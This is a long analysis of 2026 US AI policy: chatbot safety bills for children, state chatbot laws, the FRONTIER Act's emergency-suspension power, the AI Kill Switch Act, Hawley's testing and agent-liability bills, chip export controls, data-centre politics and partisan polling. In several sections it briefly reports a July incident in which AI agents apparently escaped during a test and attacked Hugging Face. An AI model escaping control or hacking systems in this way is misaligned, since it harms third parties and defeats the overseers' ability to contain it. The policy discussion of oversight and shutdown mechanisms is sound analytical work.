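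Blackburn told the committee in August that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Blumenthal had already called it "dead in the Senate". SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* notes that Cruz was willing to negotiate. If the chambers don't agree before 3 January, all these bills will expire.

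The House also fought over preemption. In March its Energy and Commerce Committee approved, on a party-line vote, an earlier KIDS Act that would have overridden state laws on the same subjects. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, then negotiated a new text with its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, that lets stricter state laws stand. Pallone called it "a floor, not the ceiling". The House took up the new text under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes in this case. Republicans had won only 220 seats in 2024, so at least 47 Democrats must have voted for it. Few Democrats would probably have supported the March version, though preemption was not the only change, as the negotiators also added privacy protections.

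### State chatbot laws

States have passed chatbot laws without waiting for Congress. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to look for signs that a user is suicidal, refer that user to help, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires companies to take steps to keep sexually explicit images from users they know are minors, and to remind those users at least every three hours to take a break. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, saying that its broad restrictions might end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether.

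Washington and Oregon followed in 2026. Washington's law requires companies to tell minors that a companion chatbot is not human and to take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexual content and prolonged emotional relationships, K-12 Dive reports. Both states exempt tools used in schools.

These four laws are weaker evidence of bipartisan support than the votes in Congress, because Democrats controlled both legislative chambers and the governor's office in all four states. California's bill also had Republican votes, but New York's legislators passed theirs as part of a budget, so a vote for it is little evidence of support for chatbot rules. Utah provides better evidence of Republican support. Its Republican legislature passed a law in 2025 that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' data. That law protects adults as well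 as children.

### Age checks and free speech

A company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Joe Mullin argues that even the House bill, which does not require age checks for chatbots, would push companies to check ages because they would be liable for minors they should have recognised. He says companies would collect driving licences or scan faces, and adults would no longer be able to ask a chatbot an embarrassing question anonymously. The bill states that companies do not have to collect extra information about age, but this does little to reduce their fear of being sued.

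This criticism applies more strongly to the GUARD Act because the bill makes verification compulsory. Hawley and Blumenthal answered part of it by limiting the checks to companion chatbots and letting companies rely on information that others already hold. The definition of a companion chatbot remains a problem, because general assistants such as ChatGPT also chat warmly and discuss people's feelings. If a court decided that they were designed to simulate friendship, every user would need an age check and a 17-year-old could not use one for homework. The Electronic Frontier Foundation still considers important definitions in the narrowed bill unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

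Supporters of age checks can cite a June 2025 Supreme Court decision upholding a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. But that case concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, whereas most of what a chatbot writes is legal for a child to read. Courts have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, the company whose chatbot her son had used, declined to rule at that early stage that they do.

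## Federal bills with sponsors in both parties: model safety, chips and data centres

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have jointly sponsored bills on chip exports to China, data centres, children's chatbots and the safety of the most capable models. The safety bills are the strictest, and one would let the government stop a company from training a model. None of the safety bills appears to have reached a committee vote. Bills on chips and electricity, which require much less of AI developers, have won large majorities.

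### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft he and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. BillTrack50 lists six early sponsors, three from each party. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

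The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 uses the same definition. The House bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

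| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

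The June draft used a revenue test of $500 million a year, Roll Call reported. The new test covers well-funded labs with few customers, which SB 53 largely misses. But a developer has to meet both conditions, so a lab that spent billions and sold almost nothing would still have only the lightest duties.

The bill is stricter than SB 53. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas California lets a company promise very little in its framework. Large developers would need a yearly audit, a requirement that California's legislators deleted. Loss of control would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

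The verification organisations would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with some chance of causing a disaster could pass if it was useful enough. The 2023 pause letter had asked for safety beyond a reasonable doubt. There is no agreed method for weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent organisations could easily reach opposite conclusions. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable commentary, notes that only the very large developers face this judgement. For the others, auditors check only whether the company followed its own framework.

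The verification organisations would also have near-total immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take on the work without some protection, but this much protection removes a strong reason to be careful. The Commerce Department could still revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had approved turned out to be unsafe.

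The official in charge could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The bill requires that official to consider more efficient training methods, which are one of the best reasons to lower a threshold. As better methods allow models trained with less compute to gain dangerous abilities, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

### An emergency order as a conditional pause

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The process has four steps:

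1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The burden of justifying the order is on the secretary.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
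4. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

An order could therefore last 135 days, or 225 days with a renewal. The renewed order would be longer than the six months requested in 2023. The order would normally also cover any model the company made by modifying the suspended one. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and an executive who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

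This is a conditional pause. It temporarily halts work on models above a stated level, but unlike the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, it applies to one company at a time and only after an official has identified a specific danger.

Much depends on how officials read "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending". The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The July attack fell well short of that, so to suspend OpenAI's model, the secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could soon do something far worse. But the power does cover internal use, which is relevant because the July agents escaped during a test, not after a release.

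The secretary is a political appointee, who must consult the department's AI security official but can ignore the advice. A secretary might never use the power, or might use it against a company the president disliked. Congress would receive each order within three days, and a federal court in Washington could review final orders. But no court could suspend a provisional order except over a constitutional claim. A company could lose 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, about as long as the delay Anthropic imposed on itself, which Amodei called "very substantial".

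The FRONTIER Act would also take some power away from the government by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could challenge such a restriction by arguing that the department's real reason was catastrophic risk.

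### State laws and the split between the sponsors

In return for these duties, companies would face a single set of rules on catastrophic risk. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws this section targets. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, but section 9 sets no end date.

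States could still protect minors, regulate businesses and people who use AI, and apply general laws such as consumer protection laws. Section 9 also doesn't mention bans on releasing dangerous models, so a state could arguably pass the release ban from SB 1047, but not its audits.

The preemption clause divided the parties from the start. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

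That objection is weaker against the July bill, which imposes stricter duties than the state laws it would replace. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue companies. But the Commerce Department would write the regulations that specify what those duties require, and it answers to a president who has rejected most AI regulation.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws and would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him. She would then lose the bill's main Republican author, though a Senate with 56 Democrats would still need at least four Republican votes to end debate. The bill won sponsors from both parties, but their agreement broke down over state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the House sent the bill to two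 committees, and neither appears to have voted on it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their own bill in late July. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve model weights and logs for investigators. California had dropped a similar shutdown requirement when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

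Under the Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary could order a shutdown when an AI system caused certain catastrophic incidents, Crowell & Moring write. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could apply before the harm occurred. The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both. Unless the Kill Switch Act expressly mentioned section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a company might argue that only the Commerce secretary could order it to stop.

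A shutdown duty works best for models that run on the developer's own computers, because a company can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Lieu bases his case for passing the bill this year on attacks by closed models, the kind this duty suits best.

AI safety groups including ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI support the bill, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but no House committee appears to have voted on it. Moran can now recruit supporters from the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which he launched in November with Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and George Whitesides of California. More than two dozen House members have joined the caucus.

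### Hawley's bills on testing and hacking

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican behind the GUARD Act, has written two bills on advanced AI with Democrats. He and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request.

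A developer that refused to take part in the tests could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. Most AI bills set a maximum fine rather than a minimum. Developers would not have to pass the tests, however. If the department found that a model could help build a weapon, it would report this and recommend safeguards, but the company could still release the model. The bill also does not limit training or internal use.

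Hawley and Blumenthal intended the programme to gather evidence for later laws. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The sponsors define superintelligence more narrowly than Sanders and Casar do. To qualify, an AI would have to work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. No ban depends on this definition, so any vagueness in it would matter less than in the Sanders–Casar bill.

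By June 2026 the bill had not moved since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. It may survive as part of a larger package, since a draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes a title with almost the same section headings, alongside the GUARD Act and children's online safety rules.

Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, responds to the summer's attacks. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors generally have to show that a person knowingly broke into a computer. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the bill is meant to deal with such cases.

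MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop offenders. Liability would depend on what a company knew about its agent's abilities, so the bill could cover a model regardless of how much it cost to train.

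This approach does not require senators to agree on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but that companies should pay for damage their products cause. He also rejected the antitrust exemption that AI companies want. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him answering "no, no, no" to their proposals.

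Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes him as at odds with the White House and many of his fellow Republicans. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, acknowledged the concerns but emphasised the technology's uses. The clearest support came from Democrats. Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" accord because companies could stop feeling bound by it, and Andy Kim of New Jersey wanted Congress to act faster. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

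Liability applies only after the damage is done, so it deters a company only up to the amount the company could pay. Courts would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Companies may also try to pass the cost on to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can shift the cost of a lawsuit, but not a criminal conviction.

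| Bill | Lead sponsors | What would trigger action | What the government could do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | A model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend training, release or internal use | Referred to House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | AI causes certain catastrophic incidents | Order a shutdown | Introduced in the House |
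| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | A developer above 10^26 operations refuses testing | Bar release and fine the developer | Referred to a Senate committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | An agent hacks and the company was reckless or lacked safeguards | Prosecute or sue | Announced in October 2026 |

### Chip exports to China

Export controls limit the compute that China can gather, as a compute cap would, but without restricting any American developer. Members of both parties accept the security case for them. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to chips that foreign companies rent over the internet. The same month its Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would have let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can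 with arms sales.

The main dispute is between Congress and the president. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records released by Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent, and they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 22 days if they were about as fast as an H100 and ran at 35 per cent utilisation. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

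Supporters of tighter controls have twice tried to use the annual defence bill. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after Nvidia lobbied against it. In late 2026 members circulated new wording drawn from several bills:

- The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them.
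- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location, which Barnett also recommends as groundwork for a compute cap.
- The MATCH Act concerns the equipment that makes chips, and would press allied countries to match American controls.

A scandal at Nvidia helped the push for chip restrictions. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors. According to Lau and colleagues, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

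Negotiators were still working on the text at the start of December. Trump could veto a bill that overrules his own sales policy, but when he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, both chambers overrode him with more than two-thirds of the vote. The chip measures have already passed a House floor vote, but it is uncertain whether they will become law.

### Data centres and electricity bills

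Some opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, while others want to slow AI down. These concerns call for different laws. Making data centres pay the full cost of their power lines would ease much of the worry about bills, but not the worry about losing control of AI. A pause on training large models would do little for the neighbours of a data centre that already runs chatbots or streams films.

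In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that combines both concerns. It would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards, including protections for workers and consumers. Neither lead sponsor is a Republican, and no committee appears to have voted on the bill. It would be an indirect way to slow frontier AI, since developers could keep training in the data centres they already have.

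Local voters have gone much further than Congress, though published counts of the November 2026 ballot measures conflict. Crowell & Moring write that voters passed over 40 measures to restrict data centres. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a Tom's Hardware tally of about 45 measures on the ballot, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Neither count is official, but the lower figure is safer because its tally separates measures proposed from measures passed, and the higher figure is suspiciously close to the number proposed. By the lower count, roughly three in four measures passed.

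Landes attributes those votes mainly to utility bills, noise and infrastructure, not to opposition to AI research. A town that rejects a data centre stops one building, and the company can look for another site. But some candidates connected the issues, including William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan. He campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause on AI development. An exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but it combined the two, so it cannot show which mattered more.

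The broadest agreement in Congress is on electricity. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September. It would change the federal permitting process and direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission between states, to protect other customers from the energy and transmission costs of data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance it. The chamber has 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so at least 20 Democrats and 26 Republicans voted yes.

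The bill can attract senators who want cheaper power and senators who want to build faster, including some who would like more data centres, so a yes vote is poor evidence of concern about AI. The vote was also procedural. On 18 November the bill still faced amendments and a Senate vote on final passage.

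## What Republican and Democratic voters say

In polls, Republican and Democratic voters give nearly the same answers on safety testing and deepfakes. They differ more over slowing AI down, though far less than President Trump and Bernie Sanders do. Senate votes reveal little about the AI rules the public wants, because senators can vote for an electricity bill without caring about AI.

### Results by party

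Polls on AI differ in method and in who pays for them. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruit people at random, which makes their joint AP-NORC polls more trustworthy than most. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports their latest results on AI. Many other pollsters, including YouGov (2026) in its polls for The Economist, question people who have signed up to online panels and then weight the answers to match the population. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that Public First, a London firm, also polled online for Politico. That poll began the day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, when AI was getting heavy news coverage.

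Some poll sponsors take a side. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives figures from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, shared the poll of Republicans reported in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll about the Sanders–Casar bill by Data for Progress, a progressive firm.

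The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people on each proposal and shows them arguments for and against it before asking for their opinion. Its results are in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The table gives percentages. For the Politico poll, the party columns show people who voted for Trump or Harris in 2024.

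| Question, as reported | Pollster, date and sample | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? (too fast) | AP-NORC, published October 2026, adults | 64 | about half | about three-quarters |
| Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? (too quickly) | YouGov for The Economist, 29 May–1 June 2026, adults | 65 | 66 | 71 |
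| Pause AI development or continue? (pause) | Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | 48 | 44 | 58 |
| Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | Data for Progress, September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | 68 | 63 | 72 |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 82 | 83 | 84 |
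| Require safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, same survey | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Mandatory, voluntary or no testing? (mandatory) | Americans for Responsible Innovation, published May 2026, Republican voters | – | 71 | – |
| Require a government test before use, for AI that makes important decisions about people | Program for Public Consultation, 30 July–7 August 2025, 1,202 adults | 79 | 84 | 81 |
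| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | Program for Public Consultation, same survey | 80 | 83 | 78 |
| Require labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | Program for Public Consultation, same survey | 80 | 83 | 81 |

Even Trump voters slightly preferred a pause to continued development, by 44 per cent to 40, while Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 to 28. The parties were five points apart on AI's speed in early June and about 25 points apart in the AP-NORC poll published in October. Trump argued against slowing down in the meantime, and Republicans may have followed him. But the two polls used different methods, so part of the change may not be real.

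The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so respondents could not support the ban without the pause. The proposal's 63 per cent support among Republicans is still striking for a bill that seems to have no Republican sponsor. Voters can support such a ban without expecting extinction, and many people evidently take the danger seriously without thinking it certain. In a YouGov poll, only 22 per cent agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, while half disagreed. In the Politico poll, 61 per cent of Trump voters and 72 per cent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

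The agreement on testing is probably real, but the small gaps between the parties mean little. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for its whole sample. The margin for its roughly 339 Republicans is about 7 points, and a gap of less than 10 points between the parties could easily be chance. In one of its questions, 66 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats supported a formal review before release. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a similar result from the same group, with support from 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats.

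The Maryland question on testing is about AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. That is closer to Colorado's 2024 act than to the FRONTIER Act, so the question is weak evidence of what voters think about testing frontier models.

Republicans were at least as keen as Democrats to restrict deepfakes. Yet Republican senators blocked a bill on deceptive election media in 2024, and a judge struck down California's laws on the subject. Legislators writing a ban must decide who will judge whether a video is parody, a question survey respondents can leave open. The Pew Research Center (2025) also found that Americans think it is important to be able to tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work.

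Few polls on chatbots for children report results by party. The best evidence of how each party's voters see the issue is still the votes in Congress, including the Judiciary Committee's 22–0 vote for the GUARD Act.

### How the wording changes the answer

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Support for the ban was 42 points lower in the second comparison because voters had another way to express their concern.

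The institute found the same pattern when it asked about local data centres. Some 57 per cent would ban a data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent would if the alternative came with safety rules and job protections.

The institute described "no regulation" as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users, which made the option easy to reject. Its question on whether government review should be required or voluntary is a fairer test, because the Trump administration runs a voluntary process. Voters preferred required review by 65 per cent to 22.

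Estimates of support for some kind of halt therefore range from 21 per cent to 68 per cent within about three months. Politico's 48 per cent falls between them because respondents could choose only pausing or continuing, not strict rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits the other results fairly well.

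A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. 8 in 10 chose care and 2 in 10 chose speed (Balara, 2025), but respondents could choose care without accepting that China might win. AP-NORC found that slightly fewer than half of adults think it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about 8 in 10 say the same about human control of AI. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China.

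The phrase "stay ahead" also implies that the United States leads in AI, which few Americans believe. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June 2026 which country was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said the United States, 36 per cent said China, and a third were not sure. Republicans also put China ahead, by 30 per cent to 17. A better survey question would distinguish a pause that China joins from one it does not, since the strongest objection applies only to a pause without China.

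The Maryland researchers told respondents that caution would hurt innovation and that companies can respond to risks faster than governments. Between 59 and 69 per cent found each argument against regulating decision-making AI convincing, but 77 to 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, so at least 36 per cent must have been convinced by an argument on each side. Support for testing still reached 79 per cent, almost the same as in 2024. This is good evidence that people can hear objections without changing their minds, but slower innovation is a distant drawback, and they might answer differently if a rule made the chatbot they use at work more expensive.

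People without a firm view may mostly say the pace of AI is about right when a poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 per cent saying too quickly, 19 per cent about right, 2 per cent too slowly and 16 per cent not sure. In the AP-NORC results, 64 per cent said too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow, which adds up to 99 per cent. The share worried about speed barely differs. These are different polls taken seven months apart, so they can only suggest this explanation, and only a survey that randomly varied the options could confirm it. On a pause, 22 per cent of Politico's respondents did not know, but the share was lower among both Trump and Harris voters, so it was higher among people who had voted for neither.

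When the AI Policy Institute described testing as a matter of national security, 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats approved. When it asked whether government or companies should lead on safety standards, 67 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans chose government. Either gap could be due to chance, but Republicans also showed more support for export controls and cybersecurity rules. A sponsor seeking Republican votes could reasonably talk about security.

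### How much AI mattered in November 2026

In the NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. Lawmakers and lawyers have since quoted the combined figure of 56 per cent. Nazzaro and Frazin say in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the question was about data centres, but Crowell & Moring says it covered both AI and data centres.

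NBC's figures probably come from a poll that the firm SSRS ran for several news outlets. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) describes that poll as covering tens of thousands of voters, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, so sampling error is probably too small to be the problem.

But the question measures how much people cared, not what they wanted. Voters who want more data centres, cheaper electricity or a halt to frontier training could all have answered "crucial". The exit poll also found that 76 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community, which shows what voters want, but only on building data centres.

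People object to data centres for many reasons. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by academic survey researchers, reports their August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 52 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats opposed local data centres. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. In an AP poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about 60 per cent of voters in each party supported limiting new data centres. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 4 in 10 Republicans.

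The Republican polling firm Cygnal got a very different number. Brent Buchanan, who runs it, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when the firm asked what drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two results are compatible if Cygnal made voters choose among issues. An exit poll that asks about each issue separately lets a voter call several of them major, but a voter can pick only one main issue. Cost of living was a much stronger candidate for that choice. CBS News (2026) reports that majorities of young, Latino and women voters called it crucial, compared with 23 per cent of all voters for data centres.

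Data centres may still have shifted some votes. The August survey found that opponents of local data centres favoured the Democratic House candidate by 48 per cent to 25, and the link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This does not prove that data centres changed anyone's mind, since people who dislike Trump may also have come to dislike an industry he praises. Local votes showed clearer opposition. Limits on data centres won 40 of 41 contests in the Ballotpedia count that Mills cites, a higher success rate than the Tom's Hardware tally suggested.

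### Why agreement among voters has produced few federal laws

The low priority voters give AI is part of the explanation. A member of Congress who ignored AI before 2026 lost few votes by it, and Cygnal's 1 per cent figure suggests that this was still largely true in November. The pressure is growing, and the Los Angeles Times reports that possible presidential candidates rushed out AI plans in September. But low priority cannot be the whole explanation, because a bill that few voters are thinking about can pass easily if nobody powerful opposes it. In 2025, when AI mattered less to voters, the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2.

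Organised opposition matters more for bills that would cost companies money. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act after Nvidia lobbied against it, and the governors of California and New York softened safety rules under pressure from technology companies. But companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws lost the Senate vote by 99 to 1. Companies have been much better at stopping or weakening bills than at getting their own passed. Trump's veto is a bigger obstacle. AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, but most Republicans in Congress have no reason to defy him over an issue that few of their voters rank first.

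Voters' support also splits once the details arrive. The AI Policy Institute asked who should regulate while Congress decides:

| | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| States may act until Congress passes a law | 50 | 47 | 54 |
| States may set their own rules indefinitely | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Bar states from regulating AI | 16 | 20 | 16 |

The institute reads this as 70 per cent who want states to keep some authority. In the same table, 66 per cent would either bar state rules now or accept a federal law overriding them. Both sides of the argument over the FRONTIER Act could cite these figures, and the bill's sponsors split over this point.

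Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well, according to The Washington Times (2026). Democrats are keener on government-led standards but have less faith in the government that would write them, probably because Trump runs it. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that when Pew asked specifically about the US government, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in it. Fox News also found voters divided over who should regulate AI.

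Vagueness in voters' views explains the delay on a pause or a ban better than the delay on testing, because voters have a fairly specific view on whether testing should be compulsory. Among Republicans in the May poll, 71 per cent wanted mandatory testing, 17 per cent preferred voluntary testing and 12 per cent wanted none. But Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to require testing has sat in a Senate committee since September 2025, and the federal testing process is still voluntary.
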